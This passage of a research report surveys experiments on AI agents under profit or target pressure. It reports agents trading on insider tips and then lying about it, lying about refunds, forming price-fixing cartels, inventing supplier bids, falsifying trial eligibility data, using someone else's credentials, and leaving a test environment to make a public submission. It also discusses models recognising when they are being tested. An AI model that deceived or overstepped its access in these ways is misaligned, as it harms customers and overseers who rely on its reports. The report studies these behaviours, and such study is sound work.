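Single agents traded on the tip in 35% of runs, and teams of three did so in 68%. Among those that traded, about nine in ten gave a misleading report, and nearly all of these kept up the deception when questioned. Under the strongest ("existential") pressure, teams traded on the tip in 96% of runs. Agents under that pressure still traded on it at high rates when instructed to behave ethically.

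The job descriptions may explain part of the difference between teams and single agents. The first member of each team is supposed to pass on "public and private market signals", which could suggest that private tips are fair to use. The models also came from families well behind the best of late 2026, and an automated judge classified their behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to what current trading agents would do.

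Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and the teams' rate of trading on the tip fell from 68% to 37%. They then used a smaller model trained for honesty to guide each model's answers word by word. The share of team runs that ended in sustained deception fell to 15%, from 62% originally.

The effect of pressure outside such scripted scenes is less clear. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether agents sent more misleading messages when their revenue was falling, and found no significant increase. But its estimate was so imprecise that the odds of a misleading message could have more than doubled without the study detecting it.

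Misconduct under pressure may not even be profitable, though the evidence here comes from a task very different from trading. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models choose internet memes, some of them harmful, to post for points. When the models needed to reach a target to stay in the game, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. But six of the ten earned a lower return than they had without the pressure, and GPT-5.1's return fell by more than four fifths. In tournaments, the ethical agents finished higher overall.

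### What the law covers

American law forbids spoofing, which it defines as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the ...". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, says in guidance quoted by Byrd that reckless trading does not count as spoofing. The CFTC resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one with a record $920 million settlement. But an agent that learned to spoof by trial and error, for an owner who never wanted it to, may not break any rule. Mizuta cites a legal scholar who reached a similar conclusion about people who build trading programs without meaning to manipulate the market.

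Mizuta suggests requiring builders to prevent their agents from manipulating the market. Byrd proposes that regulators recommend or require that firms use several detectors, each trained on a different kind of misconduct, as evidence of an honest effort. This would give firms a standard to meet, but an agent trained against known detectors might learn forms of misconduct that they miss.

A broker or an exchange can enforce limits on size and leverage without judging intent, by checking the account and refusing any order that exceeds them. These limits can also make manipulation less profitable. In Byrd's simulation, the free agent earned about $100,000 a day when its passive orders were for 1,000 shares and about $24,000 when they were for 750. The honest agent made far less than either amount, so a cap would have to be below 750 shares to remove the incentive to manipulate entirely, and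 it would also restrict investors with honest reasons to place large orders.

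## Do language-model agents skip professional safeguards to meet a target?

Like the trading contests, Vending-Bench ranks language models by the money they end with, in this case their bank balance after running a simulated vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, built the test. The model starts with $500 and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. It must find suppliers, bargain, set prices and answer customers, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages a run, according to TechFeed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says that the current version includes suppliers who try to cheat the model, and that the headline score is an average of five runs. In another version, the Arena, several models run rival machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other.

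### Profit and conduct in the vending business

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,018, compared with the previous record of $5,478. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it did so partly by telling a customer it had paid a refund when it hadn't, trying to coordinate prices with competitors, and deceiving suppliers about its past orders. Claude World, a fan site, adds that the model's end-of-year review listed unpaid refunds as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model also falsely told one supplier that it bought from nobody else, and got a 40% price cut. In the Arena, it recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

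Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. The testers found none of the lies about refunds or attempts to control competitors that they had seen in other recent Claude models. Its balance was also much lower than those of earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. In Andon Labs' other, internal business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). With so few runs, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a competing offer. It still earned less than Opus 4.7 when working alone and finished behind both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

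Opus 5 then set a record of $11,182 in July, working alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented supplier bids during that run. In the Arena, it came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with $7,400. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced the day after that round that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

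Most of this is bad conduct rather than lost safety margin, but it has a similar cause, because not paying a refund leaves the balance higher and keeping a promise adds nothing to it.

### Did better conduct cost Opus 4.8 money?

Most of the evidence links Opus 4.8's poor results to behavior that honesty doesn't require. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless-sounding "membership". It often left its vending machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' and refused to cut the price when sales stopped.

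Bargaining is the only weakness that honesty may partly explain. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and recent Claude models had bargained partly by lying. Nobody has shown how much of the difference came from lying rather than skill. Unpaid refunds probably matter less, since they saved Opus 4.6 only hundreds of dollars in a year. The "membership" alone cost more than Opus 4.6's final balance.

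The reasoning-effort setting also caused some of the shortfall. When Andon Labs reran the test with Opus 4.8 at "High" effort instead of "Max", the model did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The company suspects that long reasoning fills the model's context window, so the model has to condense its history more often and loses more information.

The same change in training may have caused both the change in conduct and the vulnerability to fraud. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Anthropic dropped a part of Opus 4.7's training that taught business skills and resistance to adversarial agents, after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty. A post on X listed by Backlist says that the system card, the developer's report on a new model, explains the lower score, and that weak resistance to adversarial agents was one of the failures. Anthropic's *System Card*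 (2026) does describe Opus 4.8 as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, such as when somebody plants hidden instructions in material the model reads.

Anthropic gave up some business sense to get a more honest model, but that doesn't show that honesty and business sense have to conflict. A human buyer can learn to check a supplier before wiring money without learning to lie to suppliers. Running Opus 4.8 with only honest suppliers would show how much of its shortfall came from being cheated.

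Opus 4.8 also skipped a professional safeguard when it paid suppliers without checking them. The score penalises that mistake, so further training on the same score would tend to correct it, but would not teach the model to pay refunds.

### Targets that conflict with a stated rule

Vending-Bench lets a model act freely, so it is hard to know what caused any particular lie. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (ODCV-Bench) is more controlled. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a role, some rules, a job to do on a computer and a performance target. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. Only 30 qualify, and another 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. One model treated the 25 results as data-entry errors, with no evidence, and replaced them with lower ones.

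An eligibility limit of this kind is a safety margin if a patient slightly above it would probably be fine. Exceeding the limit by half a point looks trivial compared with missing the target, and the agent's target counts only how many patients are invited, not what happens to them afterwards.

Every scenario comes in two versions, one that orders the agent to achieve the result and one that only mentions what depends on it. Four AI models judged the runs, and at least three agreed on 96.5% of the verdicts, but no human checked the verdicts. The rate of deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 63% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21%. A direct order made violations somewhat more common. In 50 pairs of runs, the model broke the rules only when ordered to get the result, and in 30 pairs it did so only when not ordered to.

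Newer models were not reliably better. The rate fell in five of nine model families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance: GPT's rate rose from 6% to 21% between versions 5.1 and 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40% to 63%.

Opus 4.7 had no failures in 80 runs of ODCV-Bench, which is compatible with failure in up to about 9% of similar scenarios. But in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs caught the same model fixing prices and lying about refunds. The difference may be due to the instructions, since ODCV-Bench states the rules, while in Vending-Bench the model is told to do whatever it takes. A developer who ran only one of the two tests would have formed a very different opinion of Opus 4.7 depending on which one it was.

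*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (November 2026) separates the sources of pressure more carefully. It tests eight models on 828 cases in investment, lending, hiring and online sales. The same kind of decision appears under three conditions, in which the agent has only a performance target, the user asks it to break the rule, or another character, such as a manager, pushes it to do so. With only a target, the models broke a rule in 10% to 30% of the cases in which they acted. The table gives the median rate for the eight models on three of the rules, with the range in brackets.

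| Rule | Target only | User asks for a violation | Another character pushes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of a holding | 25% (2–94%) | 0% (all eight) | 15% (0–81%) |
| Legal minimum wage | 1% (0–25%) | 89% (44–100%) | 10% (0–77%) |
| Ceiling on emergency prices | 33% (11–98%) | 97% (6–100%) | 33% (0–100%) |

The paper emphasises the first row, where every model refused an open request to exceed the limit but several exceeded it when they were given only a return to aim for. This is worrying because a company that tests its agent by asking it to break the rule would see no violations. But the other rows show the opposite pattern, and six of the eight models broke more rules overall when the user asked them to.

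A request to exceed the limit may draw the agent's attention to it, which could explain the first row. An agent given only a return target has to work out that a purchase would take the holding over the limit. If so, some of these violations are failures to check rather than decisions to cheat.

The percentages also leave out cases where the agent did nothing. When users asked for an illegal wage, GLM-5 took no action 71% of the time. It broke the rule in 57% of the remaining cases, or 17% of all cases.

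In a longer test, agents managed investments or set wages for 30 periods, with the target rising every ten. In the investment test, all eight models obeyed the holding limit for the first ten periods. Then the target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate reached 87.5%. In the wage test, the last target was 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320, and five of the eight models paid less than the minimum at least some of the time. Agents whose target stayed fixed never broke either rule.

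This is good evidence that the rising target caused the violations, and it suggests that a supervisor who waits for the violation rate to rise gradually may get no warning. It doesn't show how the agents would treat a target that was difficult but achievable within the rules, which is probably more common at work.

### When the task cannot be finished within the rules

An agent given an impossible task should stop and say so. Jiang and Tang tested whether agents do this in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026). In one example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After trying every train, the agent decided the urgency justified an exception and chose a flight.

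OpenAI's GPT-4o satisfied 71% of the checks on its rules under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure, while its task success rate rose from 61% to 69%. A task counted as a success even if the agent broke a rule to reach the goal, so anyone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that pressure improved the agent.

Llama-3-70B became slightly more successful when it broke the rules, but the other three models in the main comparison became both less compliant and less successful. Jiang and Tang argue that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse by helping a model justify its violations. Five models are too few to establish that, particularly since Llama-3-70B scored fairly high on their measure of such justification but had the smallest drop in compliance. All five are also old by the standards of late 2026.

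Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, studied a cause that developers control directly. Developers often instruct agents to keep working until a task is complete, because this improves results on long tasks. Lee and colleagues wrote three tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a documented rule:

- reducing a store of records to its size limit, when that would mean deleting records under a legal hold;
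- releasing a new version of a program that the release manager has not approved;
- sending a partner a customer list that includes people whose data the privacy policy protects.

The agent could always stop and report the problem. In some runs, the researchers told it to see the task through and repeated the message up to six times if it tried to stop. Across four models, this raised the violation rate from 29% to 58%. The one commercial model, GPT-5.6-luna, went from no violations in 48 runs to 13. A program checked the final state of the files, so these figures do not depend on an AI judge.

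The same instructions helped on a separate set of difficult optimisation problems, where agents submitted a valid solution in 79% of runs instead of 60%. A developer who chose instructions by that score would adopt the persistent version without seeing its drawbacks.

The user's behaviour also mattered. With the persistence instructions on, the three other models broke the rules in 65% of runs when the user said, in effect, "I trust you, keep going", and in 42% when the user asked the agent to justify each step but never mentioned safety or the rule.

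### Safeguards in software

The second of these tasks involves a safety margin that software engineers keep every day. Tests catch some faults before release, and backups let engineers undo a mistaken deletion. A colleague reviews each change, and a staged release lets a few users try a new version before everyone gets it. All of these take time, and they can look unnecessary when the code is sound.

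The three models with public weights released the unapproved program in 67% of runs without the persistence instructions and in 98% with them. GPT-5.6-luna never released it, but it failed the records task in 11 of 16 runs with the persistence instructions. An agent that respects one safeguard may therefore ignore another, so a company would have to test each separately.

Tests also pose a problem because they are both a safeguard and a common score for coding agents. They cover only what somebody thought to check. A reviewer may also object that a change is hard to maintain or solves the wrong problem, but an agent scored only on tests gets no credit for avoiding those faults. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build coding agents and a survey of another 80. One problem that emerged was that existing tests become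 the standard of correctness "simply because they exist".

Code review is also under strain, because agents write code faster than people can understand it. Lyu and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that by May 2026 its coding agent had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets less attention, and the safety margin shrinks even if no agent breaks a rule. Interviews can show that builders see this happening, but they can't show how many more faults reach users.

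Some agents have also bypassed safeguards outright. During testing, Opus 4.6 had to submit a code change but lacked the necessary credentials, and it used another person's without permission instead of asking for its own. Lee and colleagues describe two OpenAI evaluations from 2026. In one, agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to solve security problems, some of which may have had no solution. In the other, a model was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but the task documentation asked for a public submission. The model left its isolated test environment and made one.

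Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic's system card reports that Opus 4.8 takes far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and is much less likely to leave flawed code unreported. When Opus 4.8 summarised coding sessions that contained flaws, it mentioned the flaws 96% of the time.

### Did the agents know better?

An agent may break a rule because it never learned the rule, lost track of it, or knowingly disregarded it. A clearer instruction may fix the first two problems, but the third requires different incentives or a control the agent can't bypass.

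ODCV-Bench asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards. Models recognised 247 of their 298 violations, or 83%, as unethical. This shows that they had the relevant knowledge, but not that they used it at the time. A person who reviews a decision against a list of possible faults will notice things she missed while making it.

In two of the scenarios, the agent checks whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and then writes a report. Models manipulated the data in 67% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in under 5% when it was for a grant renewal. Ignorance of the rule against faking results is unlikely to explain this gap. But the scenarios may differ in other ways, and each was run only about two dozen times.

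Reminders can also help distinguish the causes, since they should help an agent that has lost track of a rule more than one that deliberately ignores it. When Jiang and Tang stated the rules prominently and repeatedly, compliance under pressure rose from 33% to 41% for Qwen3-32B and fell from 54.5% to 51% for GPT-4o. This fits their view that weaker models forget rules while stronger ones find reasons to break them, although neither change is large.

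The most direct evidence that a model knowingly breaks rules is what it writes before it acts. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". Andon Labs reports many such cases, so Fable 5 knew that at least some of its collusion was wrong. The persistence study gives similar evidence about GPT-5.6-luna, which had the same documents in every run but broke the rules only after the researchers added a user or pressure to finish.

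These experiments mostly concern rules written in the agent's instructions or in the law, so they provide much less evidence about tacit norms. An agent can't knowingly disregard a margin it has never encountered, so ignorance may be a much bigger part of the problem where experts keep their margins by habit.

### Do simulated scenarios predict real conduct?

The ODCV-Bench paper says the benchmark can't estimate how often agents will misbehave in real use. Its scenarios were chosen to put the target in conflict with the rules, and most working days contain few such conflicts. A 30% violation rate in the benchmark could therefore correspond to a very low rate per task in an office. But a company that runs an agent on thousands of tasks a day would still encounter such conflicts regularly.

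Agents may also behave better or worse because they suspect a test. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that in trials by the UK AI Security Institute, Opus 4.8 distinguished real deployment data from synthetic copies 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, which suggests that it might treat real customers better. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it was "probably against the rules", and might be less careful where it expected no penalty. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that evaluators underestimate this awareness, partly because a model's written reasoning may not mention it.

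Jiang and Tang expect real stakes to add to the pressure on agents, and call their results a conservative lower bound. But real stakes could instead make agents more cautious, and their experiment can't show which would happen.

The incidents at OpenAI are better evidence that the problem extends beyond scripted scenarios. Both began as evaluations, but one involved a real company, Hugging Face, and the other a submission to a real public repository. The conditions that made violations common in the persistence study are also becoming normal. Lee and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that new users let its coding agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

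Andon Labs is well placed to compare how AI agents behave in simulated and real businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that by that month the company had installed seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with AI agents choosing the stock, prices and suppliers. If the same model ran a simulated machine and a real one under the same instructions, comparing how it handled refunds and whether it bargained honestly in each would show how well the simulation predicts its conduct towards real customers.

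## Is the expert's margin a real need or only a human limit?

A machine with quicker reactions and a steadier aim might safely do without some of the margins that human experts keep. People have argued this most openly about the head-on shot, which pilots are not allowed to take in training and which won Falco most of its fights. Nobody argues, though, that an AI agent may withhold refunds because it does so more skilfully than a person.

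### The case for taking the shot

In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, Scharre (2023) argues that much of AI's value in war will come from fighting differently from people. The AI agent Falco taught itself to take head-on shots, which a fighter pilot quoted by Scharre called "almost impossible" for humans. Game developers often slow an AI's reactions to give human players a fair chance, but Scharre writes that "war isn't fair" and expects armed forces to welcome the advantage.

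Human pilots lose little by following a rule against head-on shots, because they would probably miss. A Navy squadron commander, writing in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, estimates that a pilot in a normal head-on approach has about three seconds to judge the target's path, its range and how far ahead of it to aim, all while avoiding a collision. An agent that usually hits gives up much more under the same rule, so how much is lost by keeping a safety margin can depend on whether a human or an agent is flying.

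In combat, a safety margin can be dangerous. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering*, a 1998 training text, instructs pilots to keep a 500-foot bubble around their aircraft. It also warns that in a real fight, passing 500 feet from an enemy with forward-firing weapons may put a pilot where those weapons can reach him.

Fear is a poor guide to whether a tactic works, as Heron's Benjamin Bell pointed out to Sandboxx News. Scharre has an example from Dota 2, a computer game in which teams of heroes fight. Human players often turn cautious when their hero is badly hurt, but OpenAI's agents had a finer sense of when an attack was still worth the risk. The players' caution was partly a margin against their own misjudgement, and agents that judged better needed less of it. (A dead hero also returns to the game after a short wait, which makes boldness cheaper than it would be for a pilot.)

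Banger's wish to have an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot for him rests on a different argument, that nobody would be aboard. Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics, similarly suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that AI-flown aircraft could draw enemy fire away from human pilots. Suitable aircraft are now flying. The Greek aviation writer Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*, reports that on 26 October two uncrewed American fighters flew coordinated air-combat manoeuvres under AI control for the first time.

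### The case for keeping the distance

Quick reactions can't help an aircraft that has run out of room to turn. Suppose two jets are on a collision course at a closing speed of 1,200 mph, and one of them turns away at 9 g, which is punishing for a pilot. If it starts the turn 3,000 feet from the other jet, it moves roughly 420 feet off its path before they pass, but if it starts at 500 feet, it moves only about 12 feet. This calculation assumes a perfect pilot with no delay, so the limit comes from the aircraft.

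The U.S. Air Force's *AIR OPERATIONS RULES AND PROCEDURES* (2022) requires pilots to stop any gun attack from more than 135 degrees once they are within 9,000 feet. At a closing speed of 1,200 mph, that leaves about five seconds to get out of the way. The gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials reached only 3,000 feet, so every shot Falco took from that angle was well inside the forbidden range. Debris from a target destroyed at close range is no easier to avoid than the aircraft.

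Other pilots also plan around the rules. When two aircraft approach head-on in training, each turns to its right, which the Navy text calls "simply a rule of the road". An agent that holds its course until the last moment may already have computed which way it will turn, but the human in the other cockpit doesn't know and may turn into it. Scharre accepts that unusual behaviour can be a disadvantage when an AI has to cooperate with people. For this reason, agents for Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, had to learn from records of human play.

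The simulator may also have made the tactic look better than it is. Falco had perfect information, and it never had to aim ahead of a moving aircraft because the contest's simplified gun did damage instantly.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, explain why a good simulator can fail in this way. They imagine a simulator that predicts one driving policy's accident rate almost perfectly. The developers then switch to a policy with a one-in-100-million chance of doing something odd, which confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include that reaction, and its accuracy on the old policy would not reveal the gap. Similarly, a dogfight simulator that is accurate for pilots who stay 500 feet apart may be wrong about what happens at 100 feet. Bill Gray, the X-62A's chief test pilot, said in Fortune (2024)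 that "it's all guesswork" until an agent flies.

Much of this disagreement comes from assuming different settings. Scharre and Banger have war in mind, and the 500-foot rule applies only in training. If an uncrewed aircraft attacks an enemy with no friendly aircraft nearby, nobody on its own side relies on the rule, and its owner would lose only a machine to a collision or debris. The case for the head-on shot is strong there, provided the shot works with real guns and sensors. In training fights against people, the case is very weak because the agent would risk a pilot's life to win an exercise.

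Banger's complaint that pilots carry training habits into war also matters less for a program, since engineers can load one set of limits for training and another for combat. They would have to make sure the combat limits were never used in training.

The shot may not be necessary to win. Fortune reported that some of the agents on the X-62A were beating human pilots in the air, and DARPA says its agents broke no training rules in the 2023 dogfights. Neither published a win rate, so this is only weak evidence that an agent can keep the margin and still win.

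### How much of a following distance is reaction time?

The argument about dogfights lacks numbers that would show how much of the 500 feet a better pilot could give up. For cars, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving technology company Mobileye, give a formula that separates the parts. They ask how far behind another car a driver must stay to be sure of not hitting it, even if it brakes hard without warning. The answer is

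d = v × t + a × t² / 2 + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × B)

where

- d is the smallest safe distance (if the result is negative, it counts as zero);
- v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front;
- t is the response time, before the car behind starts to brake;
- a is the most that the car behind might accelerate during that time;
- b is the weakest braking it will then apply;
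- B is the hardest braking the car in front might apply.

The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the car in front covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, or about 45 mph. The car in front brakes at 8 m/s², while the car behind might accelerate at 3 m/s² before it responds and then brake at 4 m/s².

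| | Response time of 1 second | Response time of 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 21.5 m | 2.0 m |
| Braking distance of the car behind | 66.1 m | 51.5 m |
| Braking distance of the car in front (subtracted) | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe distance | 62.6 m | 28.5 m |

The faster response removes 34 metres, more than half of the margin. About 19 of those metres come from braking sooner. The other 15 come from braking at a lower speed, because a car that may be accelerating has less time to speed up.

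Even an instant response would only reduce the remaining 29 metres to 25, because the formula allows for the car in front braking twice as hard as the car behind. With the 0.1-second response, a developer could cut the distance to 11 metres by giving the car behind brakes that could always slow it at 6 m/s². But the human driver behind that car would then have to cope with its sharper stops.

This also limits the tailgating policy from the start of the report. At this speed, a gap of 0.7 seconds is 14 metres, which is too short to be safe with the original brakes, even with an instant reaction.

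Part of the remaining distance covers uncertainty. A driver can't know how hard the car in front can brake, and if that car brakes harder than B, the guarantee fails. If the car in front hits something and stops instantly, the quick-reacting car needs 54 metres. Assuming the worst about every car would make normal traffic impossible, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to settle on reasonable values. They accept that a robotic car could respond faster and brake harder than a human driver.

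Cars driving towards each other are closer to the pilots' situation. Both have to stop, so the gap they need is the sum of their stopping distances. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verified the model, describes the responsibility for avoiding a collision as shared between them. If both are travelling at 20 metres a second and brake at 4 m/s², they need about 175 metres with one-second responses and 107 with tenth-of-a-second responses. If a machine with the faster response drives one car and a human with the slower response drives the other, they need 141 metres. The machine's faster response shortens only its own car's share of the distance.

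### Go conventions that protected nothing else

The clearest example of needless caution by experts comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Stones also affect the area around them, which players call influence. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) cites a traditional saying that there is influence on the fourth line from the edge, territory on the third and only defeat on the second.

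AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, once placed six stones along the second line. This gained it only four points of territory and gave its opponent a strong position. But the stones kept the opponent's groups apart, and AlphaGo slowly turned that into a winning advantage.

AlphaGo also invaded corners early, at the point three lines from each edge. Players had long thought this a bad opening move, because the usual sequence secures the corner but gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the usual moves and so gave the opponent less. Professionals began trying the invasion too. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, won a tournament game with another AlphaGo opening that most players would have rejected.

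Baker and Fan were writing for DeepMind, but people outside the company were impressed too. The European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* predicted that players would have to rewrite their books on corner play once they reached a conclusion about the invasion.

These conventions worked somewhat like safety margins. Players avoided moves that gave up something definite for an uncertain gain, because they couldn't calculate far enough ahead to know when the trade was worthwhile. AlphaGo could judge this better, so it didn't need the caution. The caution also protected only the player's chance of winning, which AlphaGo's score already measured in full.

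*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also made more new moves, and memorising the AI's moves doesn't fully explain the improvement.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured how professional Go play changed around February 2017, when a strong Go program first became publicly available. Before then, a professional's average move gave a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move. The gap then shrank by 0.756 percentage points, or about 30%. Players made fewer serious errors, and their worst mistake in each game was smaller. The gains were largest among younger players and early in the game,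 where the old conventions had mattered most.

Both studies used an AI program to judge the moves, so a player who picked up the program's habits would score better even where those habits were wrong. The later version of the second study, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), found that players' moves agreed with the program's more often. The 2021 version found that better moves by this measure also led to more wins, which is some reassurance that the measure reflects good play.

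Most of the old Go knowledge survived. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that AI's disruption of standard openings was modest and brief compared with four centuries of recorded games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) finds a more lasting change in the middle of the board, where professionals now sustain more complex positions, with distant groups of stones depending more on each other. So even in Go, a program's victory over the experts did not mean all their habits were useless.

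The programs also had a weakness that years of winning had not revealed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to find flaws in KataGo, a program that top professionals normally can't beat. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capture the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, used the trick by hand and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on a popular server. A Go program with such a flaw loses some games. An agent that had dropped a safety margin in an aircraft or a hospital could have a similar flaw, and the consequences of discovering it would be much worse.

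### Four questions to ask of a margin

AlphaGo could safely ignore the saying about the second line because nobody else was relying on it, the score counted everything at stake, and a mistake would have lost only one game. With following distance, it also matters whether the hazard depends on the driver. The table compares three margins from earlier sections on these four points.

| | 500-foot rule | Gradual dosing | Leverage limit |
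|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard depend on who acts? | Partly for collisions, not for debris | Mostly no, since it comes from the patient's body | Mostly no, since nobody knows future returns |
| Do others rely on the margin? | Yes, the other pilots | Yes, the staff who manage the drug | Often, lenders and employers |
| Did training or testing include the harm? | No | Yes, but with few examples | Only losses during a short contest |
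| Can an error be undone? | No | The dose can, a stroke can't | Only if the owner can afford the loss |

The Air Force manual suggests that some of the 500 feet depends on who is flying and how well they can see, because it doubles the distance to 1,000 feet for student pilots, at night and in bad weather. It also normally requires a radio warning at ten miles for pilots who might cross each other's altitude, but waives this if every aircraft has accurate data on all its opponents. That exception is a sensible model for AI, but its condition is strict, because one aircraft with excellent sensors would not qualify if the others lacked them.

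Gradual dosing looks harder to relax, since a faster decision doesn't change how a patient's blood vessels respond. The AI Clinician worked in four-hour steps, so it was slower than a nurse at the bedside, who can adjust the drug whenever the patient's blood pressure changes. A machine that read the pressure every few seconds and controlled the pump might safely make larger changes than a nurse, because it could correct a mistake sooner. Showing that this is safe would require evidence from patients treated that way, which the hospital records do not contain.

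A trading agent can watch the market all night, but it has the same short record of past returns as everybody else, and at high leverage a sudden fall can wipe out the account before the agent's fast reactions help. Whether to keep the human expert's limit on leverage depends mostly on whose money it is. Someone trading with $10,000 she can afford to lose, in an account where she can't lose more than she deposits, may reasonably let an agent borrow heavily, but a pension fund using the same agent should keep the limit.

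### Who has to prove it?

General Mark Kelly, a former head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted fighter pilots to be completely satisfied that AI-flown aircraft were safe before the Air Force bought thousands of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Javorsek, who ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust anything that exists "in simulation and modeling alone". The pilots' caution is reasonable, but their satisfaction is an imperfect test of safety because they could come to trust an agent that has a rare and dangerous flaw.

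Bell answered that an agent that wins every test must at some point count as proven. This reflects a fair worry that sceptics can always ask for more testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how much more they could ask for with self-driving cars. They put the rate of fatal accidents among human drivers at one per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at 30 mph. By the 3/n shortcut for clean records, a developer would need about 90 million miles without a fatal accident to show that its car was no worse.

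Caution can also do irreversible harm. If the sepsis agent's estimates were right, gradual dosing may lead to deaths, and a pilot who keeps 500 feet from an enemy may be shot down because of it. Anyone who demands proof before changing a margin assumes that keeping it is safer in the meantime, which is sometimes the point in dispute.

Whoever wants to remove the margin should usually have to show that it isn't needed, if a mistake would be irreversible or would hurt people who never agreed to the risk. The developer gains from the higher score, knows the agent best and can pay for the tests. Where a mistake does little harm and affects only the person who made it, as in Go, anyone should be free to try going without the margin, and its defenders should have to show what it protects.

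Dividing a margin into parts makes the burden of proof easier to meet. An engineer can measure a car's response time on a test track in an afternoon, then use the formula to calculate how much closer the car may follow. That takes far less evidence than proving from crash statistics that the whole gap is unnecessary. The remaining 25 metres depend on brakes and on other drivers, and a developer who wants to reduce them needs evidence about those factors.

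## How can experts be brought to state margins they keep by habit?

An engineer can measure the parts of a safety margin only after someone tells her the margin exists. When experts are asked to list their safety rules, the lists are usually incomplete. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell," a line quoted in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026). His example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to explain how.

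The sociologist Harry Collins gives several reasons why knowledge stays tacit. People leave some things unsaid only because nobody has asked, or because they assume everyone knows. Other knowledge is a physical skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, and some comes only from living among people who already have it. A pilot can state the 500-foot rule when asked, but a nurse may find it much harder to explain how she knows that a patient's blood pressure has settled.

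### How much do surgeons leave out?

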